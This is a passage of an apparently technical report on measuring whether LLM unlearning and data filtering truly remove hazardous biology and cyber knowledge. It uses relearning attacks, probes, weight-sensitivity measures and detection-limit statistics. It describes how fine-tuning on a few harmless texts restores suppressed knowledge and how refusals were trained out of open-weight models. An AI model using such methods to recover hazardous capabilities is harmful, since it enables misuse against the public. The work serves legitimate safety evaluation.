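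Curvature is not the only way to slow retraining. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also flatten the loss around the released weights. A small step of length $\rho$ straight downhill reduces the loss on harmful text by about

$$\rho\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) \rVert,$$

so if the slope is close to zero, the step achieves almost nothing. They report that models treated in this way after unlearning are better at resisting relearning. That may be valuable protection, but a gentle slope is no evidence that the knowledge has gone.

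### A method that withstands the test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to make unlearning more durable. They found that unlearning mainly changes a model along the few directions that account for most of the variation in its internal activity across the texts in the forget set. Retraining then reverses these changes, often by more than 90%. Their method removes the main directions from the calculation, so that unlearning acts on the many minor ones instead.

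They combined it with two earlier techniques and used Deeb and Roger's test, with further filtering of the WMDP questions.

| Dataset | Original score | RMU, before and after retraining | New combination, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

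The results are impressive, especially since the model's MMLU score stayed within about 1.5 points of the original 65.1%. With a blank of 25%, the biology score after retraining implies that less than 4% of the original knowledge came back, compared with 64% for RMU.

But Xiao and colleagues' own theory is partly about speed. It predicts that after $T$ steps of retraining, the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is about

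$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a main direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, ten steps would reverse only 2%, but 1,000 steps would reverse 90%. Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that retraining would not reliably restore the minor directions however long it lasted, because the corrections from different examples tend to cancel out. Much longer retraining would put that to the test.

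The biology score may also be too low to indicate removal. The filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, scored about 40% on the full biology test, and the strongly filtered one scored well above that after practising on other WMDP questions. A model without the knowledge could score lower on Xiao and colleagues' smaller set of questions, but if it is generally capable and has practised on four fifths of them, it should probably still do better than guessing on the rest. At one setting of the new method, the score fell during retraining, from 25.6% to 24.2%. The treatment was most likely still disrupting the model's answers, which would make it unusually durable suppression.

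The Years result is easier to reconcile with removal, since clues in the options are less useful for guessing a date. The final score of 30.9% nearly matches the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger's blank reached on the birthdays. But durable suppression could produce the same score. Retraining a true blank in the same way, trying several learning rates and running an open-book test would help distinguish removal from suppression.

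### Facts and skills

A relearning test depends on training material that cannot teach what the tester measures. Separate facts meet this condition fairly well, but skills usually don't. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on one set of problems should improve a model's performance on almost any other, whether or not the model once had the skill. They therefore removed the skill questions from WMDP.

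A tester can still look for remaining skills by retraining the model on unrelated, harmless text. If the model regains the ability to plan experiments after training on history articles, it probably never fully lost that ability, because the articles are unlikely to have taught it. But if the ability doesn't return, the tester learns little, because unrelated text may not be enough to bring it out.

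The alternative is to accept that the training will teach the model something, and to measure how much by also training a blank, a model of similar general ability that never had the skill. Suppose that after 600 practice problems, an unlearned model's success rate on new programming problems rises from 5% to 40%, while the blank's rises from 5% to 15%. Practice alone could explain 10 points of the unlearned model's 35-point rise, and the other 25 would be evidence of a skill that survived. Without the blank, the tester could not tell how much of the rise came from practice alone.

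Blank models, which never learned the capability being tested, are hard to make for skills. A developer can filter out papers on a particular group of viruses, but planning an experiment or troubleshooting a failed one draws on knowledge from across science. A model trained without all of that material would be weaker in many other ways and would probably learn more slowly, making the unlearned model's recovery look too fast by comparison. For the practical skills that matter most for misuse, a relearning test can therefore show that a capability survived, but it has no well-defined detection limit.

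## Traces inside the model

Question tests, prompts and retraining all rely on a model's answers. A tester with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity as it processes a text. Knowledge that no longer affects the answers might still be detectable there, which would lower the detection limit. Calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

### Linear probes

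A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The tester runs many texts through the model, records its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, and gives each text a label, such as whether the answer it contains is right. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the label from the total. If it predicts the labels of new texts better than chance, the activity contains information about the label.

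A tester could train a probe to pick out the correct option in WMDP questions. Lucky guesses add as much noise to the probe's score as to the model's, and training the probe uses up some of the questions. With half of the 1,273 biology questions left for testing, the detection limit rises from 5.5% to 7.8%. The probe is therefore an improvement only if it reveals at least 1.4 times as much of the remaining knowledge as plain questions do. This is plausible for suppressed knowledge. Plain questions revealed only 12% of what the RMU-treated Zephyr model knew, which put the detection limit at 44%. A probe that revealed half would lower the limit to about 16%.

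A probe can miss knowledge that is still in the weights, because it reads the model's activity, which reflects only what the model computes from a particular text. RMU scrambles the model's activity on hazardous text at one layer, so a probe on a later layer may find nothing even if the weights that store the facts have hardly changed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to compare five unlearning methods, and RMU appeared to leave the least behind. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained an RMU-treated Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set, and its WMDP biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost the original 69.8%. This evidence is indirect because the probes looked for traces of fictitious authors, not biology, so the results don't show the same model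 passing a probe test and failing a retraining test.

A probe can also learn the answers itself. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a probe has 4,096 weights and can usually sort that many texts into two groups even if the groups are random. WMDP has only 3,668 questions, so success on the training questions isn't evidence that the model has the knowledge. Success on new questions may come from a pattern, such as correct options tending to be longer. Deeb and Roger's precautions for relearning tests also work here. They are to test on facts independent of the training facts, and to compare the result with that of the same kind of probe trained on a model that never had the knowledge.

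### Removed and residual information

Goel and colleagues tested whether a model's activity still reveals that a text belonged to the forget set. They used TOFU's fictitious authors and the models Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). On Llama, ordinary probes could still detect the forget set after every unlearning method tested.

They then compared each model before and after unlearning. Let $Y$ be the label (forget set or not), $B$ the activity of the original model and $U$ the activity of the unlearned one. The information about $Y$ in the original model has two parts:

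$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{residual}}.$$

The removed part is in the original model only, and the residual part is in both. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues trained two probes together, one on each model's final layer, and penalised them for disagreeing about the same text:

$$I_{\text{residual}} = H(Y) - \min_{f_1,\,f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right].$$

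Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, which is at most one bit, and $H_f$ is the average loss, in bits, when probe $f$ predicts the label. The minimum is over pairs of probes that make the same predictions. Better probes might find more information about the label, so the result is a lower bound.

| Method | Residual, Llama | Residual, Gemma | Residual, Qwen | Removed plus residual, Llama |
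|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of it | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | Not reported |

If the two labels are equally common, 0.41 bits corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 86%, 0.08 bits to 66%, and 0.002 bits to 53%.

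The retrained models are useful blanks. A probe might separate the forget set from other texts merely because they are about different people, but it could do the same with a retrained model, where the residual was almost zero. With only one retrained model per family, though, the variation between blanks is unknown, so the measure has no limit of blank yet.

The last column adds removed and residual information. This total should be the same for every method, because it describes the original model before unlearning, but for Llama it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and the other two families show a similar spread. At least one Llama total must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which exceeds the 0.08 bits that RMU is estimated to have left behind. That estimate is therefore unreliable, although the ranking of the methods may well be right.

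Goel and colleagues also tested whether the residual part predicts how well attacks work. Its correlation with attack success was between 0.60 and 0.71, depending on the model family, for fine-tuning on a few harmless samples, and between 0.45 and 0.56 for removing a direction from the model's internal activity. A standard membership inference attack was a weaker predictor in every case, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. Based on the squared correlations, the residual part accounts for about 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success, so an auditor can use it as a warning sign but not to determine how many facts an attacker could recover.

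The two probes can also score individual questions. If they give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a question belongs to the forget set, its risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|).$$

One question about an author the model was meant to forget got 0.92 and 0.85, for a score of 0.82. Another got 0.95 and 0.17, for a score of 0.12, which is about the same as the score for a question the model was meant to keep. Scores for individual questions could help find a small part that was not removed and that an average would hide.

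The probes behind a high residual score only have to agree in their predictions, and they may agree for different reasons, so Goel and colleagues go too far in calling such a score an "undeniable red flag". RMU pushes the representations of all hazardous text towards one point, which could make that text easy for a probe to recognise. If a probe could also identify the text from the original model's activity, the measure would count this effect of RMU as residual knowledge. Comparison with a retrained model can't reveal this error, because the retrained model never underwent RMU.

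A model can also recognise a text without retaining the information in it, so even a genuine trace of the forget set may not be knowledge that anyone could use.

### Distance from retrained models

Another approach is to compare a treated model's activity directly with that of retrained models. Yong and colleagues, whose ten retrained image classifiers appeared earlier, measured similarity with centred kernel alignment:

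$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

Each row of $X$ is one model's representation of an image, and $Y$ holds the other model's representations of the same images. The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of images. Two models therefore get a high score if they group images in the same way, even when the numbers in their representations differ.

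To decide whether a treated classifier differed from the ten retrained ones, Yong and colleagues resampled the retrained models 10,000 times and calculated the normal range of similarity each time. They reported a difference if the treated classifier fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, "no signature" if it did so in at most 5%, and an inconclusive result otherwise. This is close to a limit of blank for an internal measure, and ordinary unlearning tests could usefully copy the inconclusive category. The method would take a lot of computation for a language model, since retraining ten models at the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' would take about 154,000 processor-hours.

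The similarity score does not measure how much knowledge is left. The original classifier, which still recognised the class to be forgotten 98.65% of the time, had a similarity of 0.58 to the retrained models. The classifiers treated with SCRUB and with another method, Amnesiac, no longer recognised the class at all, but their similarities were lower, at 0.52 and 0.09. If lower similarity meant more remaining knowledge, both would have kept more than the untreated classifier.

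Side effects probably explain part of the distance. On images of the forgotten class, SCRUB shifted the average representation in nearly the same direction as retraining, with an agreement of 0.93 on a scale from −1 to 1. On images it was meant to leave alone, the agreement was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for another retrained model. Still, some of the mismatch may reflect retained knowledge of the forgotten class, since Yong and colleagues report that it was associated with faster recovery of that class in relearning tests.

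### Changes in sensitivity

Ataee and Triantafillou examine the weights instead of the activity. Their framework, TRIAGE, measures how strongly the model's loss on a set of texts $C$ responds to small changes in each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They calculate this before and after unlearning and express the overall change as a percentage of the original value. They do this separately for forget text, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. They then use the three percentages to assign each treated model to one of four classes, applying the rules in the order shown.

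| Class | Rule | Methods in the class (Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP) |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three changes are below 1.5% | 3 |
| Globally destructive | General text changes by more than 1%, and by at least three quarters as much as the larger of the other two | 4, including gradient ascent |
| Partially localized | Forget text changes more than adjacent text | 1 (RMU) |
| Collateral dominant | Adjacent text changes at least as much as forget text | 4, including negative preference optimization |

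Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on four models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. A method's class often changed from one model to another. RMU was partially localized on two Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Some classifications also depend on small differences. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed forget text by 7.05% and adjacent text by 6.04%, a gap smaller than the second figure's margin of error of 1.19 points. For biology alone, the changes were 5.98% and 6.03%, which would put RMU in a different class.

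The framework helps detect collateral damage that a question test misses, but the relearning results for Llama-3.1-8B show that it can't measure how much knowledge remains. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology.

| Method | Change on forget text | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 6.06% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
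| SimNPO | 6.56% | 50.2% | 69.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 7.60% | 64.1% | 69.8% |

All five models returned to within about a point of the original score, so each had probably kept nearly all of its knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou report a correlation of 0.76 across eight models between the change on forget text and the accuracy regained, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Three of the eight were no-ops, which had lost almost nothing and so had little to regain. Among the five in the table, the correlation is −0.42. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the positive correlation depends on the no-ops.

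Qwen3-32B is an even clearer case. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer some responses to others, changed the model's sensitivity on forget text by 8.86%. It also raised the model's perplexity on that text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, by a factor of about $10^{44}$. Yet the model scored 82.8% on WMDP biology, slightly up from 81.5% before. A large internal change and an enormous rise in perplexity on the forget text therefore did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

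Ataee and Triantafillou themselves write that a change in sensitivity does not prove removal. In one case they found, relearning mostly repaired a broken model. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on general questions from 60% to 26%, close to guessing. After retraining on the 50 documents, that accuracy rose to 55%, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from about 24.5% to 41%.

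Part of that apparent recovery must have been repair, because a model that can answer questions again will do better on hazardous ones even if it has no hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on WMDP biology, so repair could account for much of the 16.5 points. The result also doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge was absent, since the broken model couldn't have answered the questions even if it had that knowledge. Reports of relearning tests should give general accuracy before and after retraining so that readers can spot such cases.

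### Signs that a model was treated

Unlearning can leave detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal activity. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell whether a language model had undergone unlearning. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten topic, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The researchers also found traces in the activity of the middle layers.

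Such a signature could help an auditor confirm that a developer applied some form of unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues also see a risk, since someone who knows that a model underwent unlearning may try to reconstruct what it lost. The signature doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge remains, because a method that removed every hazardous fact and one that only hid them could both leave a strong signature. A data-filtered model would have no such signature, because it needed no unlearning.

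### From a trace to a detection limit

Any internal measure needs its own blank. The best one is a model that never had the knowledge but went through the same unlearning, because unlearning itself changes the model's internal activity. A retrained or filtered model without that step is not quite enough. A tester could apply RMU to both the unfiltered model and one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, then run the same probe on each. The tester would need several filtered models to estimate how much the blank results vary.

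For TRIAGE, the tester would have to compare each model with its own pre-treatment version. Directly comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would fail, because corresponding weights in two separately trained networks don't necessarily have the same function.

The measure also needs a calibration curve from models with known amounts of knowledge. Knowing which unlearning method was used isn't enough to determine those amounts. Goel and colleagues found that RMU removed most of the information about TOFU's forget set from their Llama model, but Ataee and Triantafillou, using other settings, found that it barely changed a Llama model of the same size on the same dataset. Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays would be a good positive control because it stored the birthdays in the first half of its layers, so a sensitive probe on the middle layers should find most of them.

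Finally, the tester has to find out how much of the knowledge a probe detects is usable. One way is to compare the probe's results with the results of retraining, question by question. Suppose a probe identifies the correct answers to 100 questions that the model gets wrong. The tester then retrains the model on unrelated facts and asks the same questions again. If the model now answers 80 of them correctly, the probe was mostly detecting usable knowledge. If the model does no better on those 100 than on other questions it originally got wrong, the probe may have detected something the model can't turn into an answer, or the retraining may have failed to bring the knowledge out. Any questions that the retrained model answers correctly but the probe missed help show how much knowledge the probe overlooks, which the tester needs to know before treating a negative probe result as evidence of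 removal.

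## What a failure to detect allows one to conclude

One well-controlled recovery refutes a claim that a capability is gone. Five texts from the retain set brought an RMU-treated model's biology score back to 62.4%, which shows that RMU had not removed the knowledge, however many other tests found nothing. A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence. It makes it less likely that the model retains enough of the capability for the test to find, but a smaller or better-hidden remnant may still be there. Calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

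### The probability that knowledge remains

How much a clean test should reassure anyone depends on three numbers. The prior, $p$, is the probability before the test that the model still has more than a tolerated amount of the knowledge. The miss rate, $\beta$, is the probability that such a model passes anyway. The false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, is the probability that the test flags a model without the knowledge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

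$$P(\text{remains} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability that a model still has the knowledge is 90%, and the test's miss rate and false-positive rate are both 5%. Out of 1,000 models, 900 still have the knowledge, and the test misses 45 of them. The other 100 lack it, and 95 of those pass. So 140 models pass, and 45 of them, or 32%, still have the knowledge. If the miss rate is 50% instead, 545 models pass, and 450 of them, or 83%, still have the knowledge.

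A positive result from the same poor test would be far more informative. The test flags 450 of the 900 models with the knowledge and only 5 of the 100 without it, so 99% of the flagged models have it.

The miss rate depends on how much knowledge remains and how hard the tester tries to bring it out. At the detection limit, it is 5% by definition. But if a treated model still knew a tenth of the WMDP biology answers, and plain questions brought out only 12% of that knowledge, as they did with RMU, the model would pass about 81% of the time. A clean result would then lower the probability that the knowledge remains only from 90% to 89%.

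The table shows how a clean test result changes the probability that a model still has the capability, for different starting probabilities and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last two columns give the miss rate needed to bring that probability down to 10%, and the number of models with hidden knowledge the test would have to catch, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is that low.

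| Prior | After a clean test, 5% miss rate | After a clean test, 50% miss rate | Miss rate needed to reach 10% | Control models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 83% | 1.2% | 254 |
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 11% | 27 |
| 30% | 2% | 18% | 25% | 11 |

Nobody has close to 254 control models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten. Developers therefore can't make up for a removal method that usually fails by testing better. If the method usually works, they need only a moderately good test.

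### Where the prior comes from

The most obvious way to estimate the chance that an unlearning method has failed is to look at the record of similar methods. Che and colleagues attacked models treated with eight such methods, and seven of the eight models regained most of their lost score under the strongest attack. The eighth method, TAR, had damaged its model so badly that the result is hard to classify. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, estimates the chance that the next method will fail as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, where $s$ is the number of failures among $n$ past methods. This gives 80% if TAR counts as a success and 90% if it counts as a failure.

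A prior of 90% is therefore a reasonable but rough starting point for unlearning after training. It is rough because Che and colleagues' models all came from one original model, several of the methods resemble one another, and researchers may be more likely to publish attacks that work. Xiao and colleagues' method held up much better than RMU under retraining, so a developer who uses it could argue for a lower prior, although the test may have missed more of the remaining capability.

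The prior for data filtering should be lower because the model can acquire the knowledge only from documents that the filter missed or by working it out from permitted material. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for models with public weights, and cite the relearning tests by O'Brien and colleagues as part of the evidence. Some filter mistakes may also be tolerable, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can work with noisy labels if the developer uses enough computation for training.

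Models described as "filtered" can keep very different amounts of a capability. Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful text from training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. At a medium model size, this lowered the score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered model kept two thirds of the original advantage over guessing, though some of what remained may have come from clues in the questions.

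Maiwald and colleagues show how a capability can survive even when the filter catches everything it targets. They trained protein language models with and without proteins from viruses. These models learn from sequences of amino acids as ordinary language models learn from text. They then tested how well the models' rankings of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the average correlation with the measurements by 0.34 for retroviruses but only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model could apparently predict the effects of mutations in that family about as well from what it had learned about other proteins.

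Filtered models may also contain more dangerous knowledge than their answers reveal. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a framework that uses probes and fine-tuning to look for such knowledge that persists in biological models. The prior for a filtered model should therefore depend on the measured effect of its filter and on how easily the model could rebuild the capability from the data the filter left in.

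### Why similar tests share their misses

If two tests each miss 5% of models with leftover knowledge, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both will miss only 0.25%. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}).$$

The chance that the second test misses a capability the first one missed is 5% only if the misses are independent. In that case, if the prior probability that the capability remains is 90%, two clean results lower it to 2.4%. If the second test misses half of the capable models that the first one missed, the probability is 20%. If the tests always agree, it stays at 32%, the value after the first test.

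Miss rates from several tests cannot simply be multiplied if the same feature of a model can defeat them all. Suppose that, among treated models that retain the knowledge, half retain it in a form that any prompt search misses 95% of the time, and the other half in a form that any search misses only 5% of the time. Each search then misses the knowledge in 50% of these models overall. Five independent searches with that miss rate would all fail only 3% of the time, but these five all fail 39% of the time, because most of the hard-to-detect cases get past every search. If the five searches together have a false-alarm rate of 5%, finding nothing lowers a 90% prior probability that the knowledge remains to 79%, whereas multiplying the miss rates would give 23%.

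Che and colleagues' 11 attacks overlapped heavily, so a second test probably often adds little to the first. A tester can measure how much it adds by running both tests on models with hidden knowledge and counting how many of the first test's misses the second one catches.

*eDNA-based monitoring of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis and Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans with ddPCR* (Porco, Purnomo and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for two fungi that kill amphibians. Biologists tested water from 24 ponds in Luxembourg for fungal DNA and also swabbed the animals at eight of them. At one pond the swabs detected *B. dendrobatidis* and the water samples did not, while at another only the water samples detected it. Testing more water from the first pond might never have revealed a fungus that was on a frog's skin.

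The same work shows that several weak signals can together count as a detection. For the first fungus, Porco and colleagues ran 190 blanks, two of which gave a false signal, and calculated a detection limit of 2.15 copies of DNA per microlitre. Wherever a signal fell below that limit, they repeated the measurement and compared the frequency of such signals with their frequency in the blanks. Four ponds counted as positive on this evidence alone. An unlearning tester could do the same with a model that scores slightly above the blank on many separate tests without crossing the threshold on any, as long as the blanks also go through all the tests.

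### Coverage, alignment and resolution

A test with a low stated miss rate provides little evidence that a capability has been removed if it checks the wrong things. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models for text, images and sound, sets three conditions that evidence must meet before it can support a claim of unlearning.

*Coverage* means that the test reaches the different ways in which someone could get at the target. The survey distinguishes the average risk under ordinary questions from the risk under the worst way of asking:

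$$R^{\text{rob}} = \sup_{\Pi \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \Pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right].$$

Here $\Pi$ is one way of asking, such as plain questions or translated ones, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all the ways that matter. The model $P$ gives the answer $y$ to the question $x$, and $h$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the target is present in $y$. A tester can try only part of $\mathcal{Q}$, and asking more questions of the same kind makes the average more precise but doesn't cover any more of $\mathcal{Q}$.

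*Alignment* means that the score measures the intended thing, not something that usually accompanies it. The detector reduced a model's WMDP score to 0% by making it answer "I don't know". That score fails this condition as evidence of removal because it measured the detector. Marking written answers by word overlap fails for a different reason, which is that a model can leak a fact in different words.

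*Resolution* has a narrower meaning here than in a laboratory: the test can distinguish damage to the model's general abilities from damage to harmless knowledge close to the target. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by one point but halved its score on ordinary virology questions, and only the separate virology score showed the damage. Feng, Zhang and colleagues mainly want resolution in order to catch methods that delete too much. It also matters when a test finds no hazardous knowledge, because a model that fails harmless virology questions may fail hazardous ones for the same reason, even if it still has the hazardous knowledge.

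The three conditions do not specify how much evidence is needed. A test with 20 well-chosen questions could satisfy all of them and still fail to detect that a model retains a fifth of the answers. A removal claim therefore also needs a detection limit, measured against a suitable blank.

### How much may remain

A detection limit doesn't show how much leftover knowledge is safe. If a tester can detect leftover knowledge only down to 5.5% of the answers, that doesn't mean 5% is acceptable. The tolerated level has to be based on a judgement about harm, which requires people who know what an attacker would have to do and where attackers usually get stuck.

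What a failure to detect shows depends first on what the developer chose to remove. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or a wide range of relevant chemistry. No test can settle that choice, and a developer who defines the capability narrowly will find it easier to report that nothing is left.

The percentage of WMDP questions a model answers correctly doesn't directly measure how much it would help an attacker. The questions all count equally, but a weapon may depend on one difficult step. A model that knows 3% of the answers could know that step, while another that knows 20% could offer only what is in a textbook. How much a fact helps also depends on the user, as Bogen and colleagues argued.

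Proxies can diverge widely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it. It exceeded the estimated expert score of 20% on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but remained well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Someone who saw only one of these scores would misjudge how much the model could help.

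The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. With nine people in each group, such a trial would reliably detect a difference between the groups' average scores only if it were very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations or more. For a removal claim, the comparison group should use a model that never had the knowledge, because even a model without it may help people plan.

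Once experts have set a tolerated level, the tester can work out how many questions the check needs. With four answer options per question, a blank that scores 25% and a test that brings out a share $e$ of the remaining knowledge, detecting a remainder $r^*$ takes about $(1.9/(e\,r^*))^2$ questions. For a tolerated level of 5%, that is about 2,300 questions if the test brings out 80% of the remaining knowledge, and about 100,000 if it brings out 12%. Testers therefore usually gain more from improving elicitation than from adding questions.

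### Matching the limit to the release

The necessary effort depends on what people can do with the model once it is out.

| Release | What a malicious user can do | Effort the check should match |
|---|---|---|
| Behind an interface | Write prompts, many times over | The best prompt attacks, with repeated attempts |
| Customers can fine-tune it | Also train it on data of their own, within the provider's limits | Relearning at the largest budget customers can buy, including on harmless text |
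| Public weights | Change anything, with any data, for as long as they like | All of the above, attacks on the model's internals, rounded weights, and retraining on the removed material |

A provider that offers its model only through an interface can accept the highest detection limit for what is stored in the weights, because the risk depends on what prompts can bring out. The provider can also monitor use and withdraw the model if a new attack appears.

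A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model needs a detection limit that still holds after fine-tuning. Screening customers' data for hazardous text wouldn't stop the RMU-treated Zephyr model from recovering the capability, since five harmless texts were enough. The check should therefore include training the model on the kinds of text the provider's screening would let through.

Releasing weights publicly requires the lowest detection limit and the lowest probability of being wrong, because nobody can recall the copies. Reducing the probability of leftover knowledge to 1% would take about 2,800 control models if the prior probability is 90%, and about 130 if it is 30%. This difference favours filtering, which developers have sometimes cited to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

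Even perfect removal may not make it safe to release a model that others can fine-tune, because an attacker can teach it the material again. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had left out. In the most expensive case, the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, which cost $47 to $79. They estimate that undoing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would take less than $100 of computing. These recoveries are not evidence that some of the capability survived filtering, because the training supplied exactly what the filter had removed. The costs also apply only to an attacker who already has suitable data, and hazardous text could cost far more to obtain than the computing.

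Whether 0% or 3% of the knowledge survived makes little difference to an attacker who has the data. The remaining knowledge matters most to someone who doesn't have the data and wouldn't know what to look for. A developer who releases weights should therefore report both how much knowledge could remain and how hard it is to restore what was removed.

### A model statement of a negative result

A claim that a test found nothing should include enough detail for a reader to judge what the test could have found. The example below is invented.

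| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of the answers to WMDP biology questions in the cloze format that the model knows, beyond what a model without the knowledge would get right |
| Questions | 1,076 |
| Blank | Five data-filtered models of similar general ability, which averaged 29% after the same attacks and retraining. Standard deviation between them, beyond luck in guessing: 0.5 points |
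| Elicitation | Two prompt searches and one attack on internal activity, none of them fitted to the test questions |
| Relearning | 600 biology questions that share no facts with the test, four learning rates, up to 2,000 steps. The best result counts for every model, including the blanks |
| Positive control | One model with hidden knowledge, of which the procedure brought out 80% |
| Smallest remainder detectable with 95% probability | 10.5% of the answers |
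| Result | A score of 30%, below the limit of blank of 32.4%. Estimated remainder 2%, upper bound 8% |
| Not tested | Planning and troubleshooting experiments, languages other than English, 4-bit versions, retraining on the removed papers |

In the earlier formulas, five blanks give a multiplier of 2.3, and the combined standard deviation is 1.47 points, so the limit of blank is 29 + 2.3 × 1.47, or 32.4%. To exceed this limit 95% of the time, a model must have an expected score of 35.0%. That score corresponds to (35.0 − 29)/71, or 8.4% of the answers. Dividing by 0.8 to account for incomplete elicitation gives 10.5%.

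The positive control is the weakest entry, because a single model can't establish that the procedure usually brings out 80%. If the true share were 40%, the detection limit would double to 21%. The statement also doesn't include a prior, so readers must supply their own. Someone who was initially 90% sure that a remainder equal to the detection limit was present would still put the probability at 32% after learning only that the model had passed.

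### What developers have published

Wallace and colleagues come closest to such a statement about the effort behind their tests. They assume an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss from refusing, then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. The training data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer serve as a test.

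Their conclusion was about the model's capability. The fine-tuned model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High. The comparison with o3 and other public models suits a decision about added risk, but the results can't show how much knowledge any filtering removed, because none of these models is a blank (a model without the knowledge).

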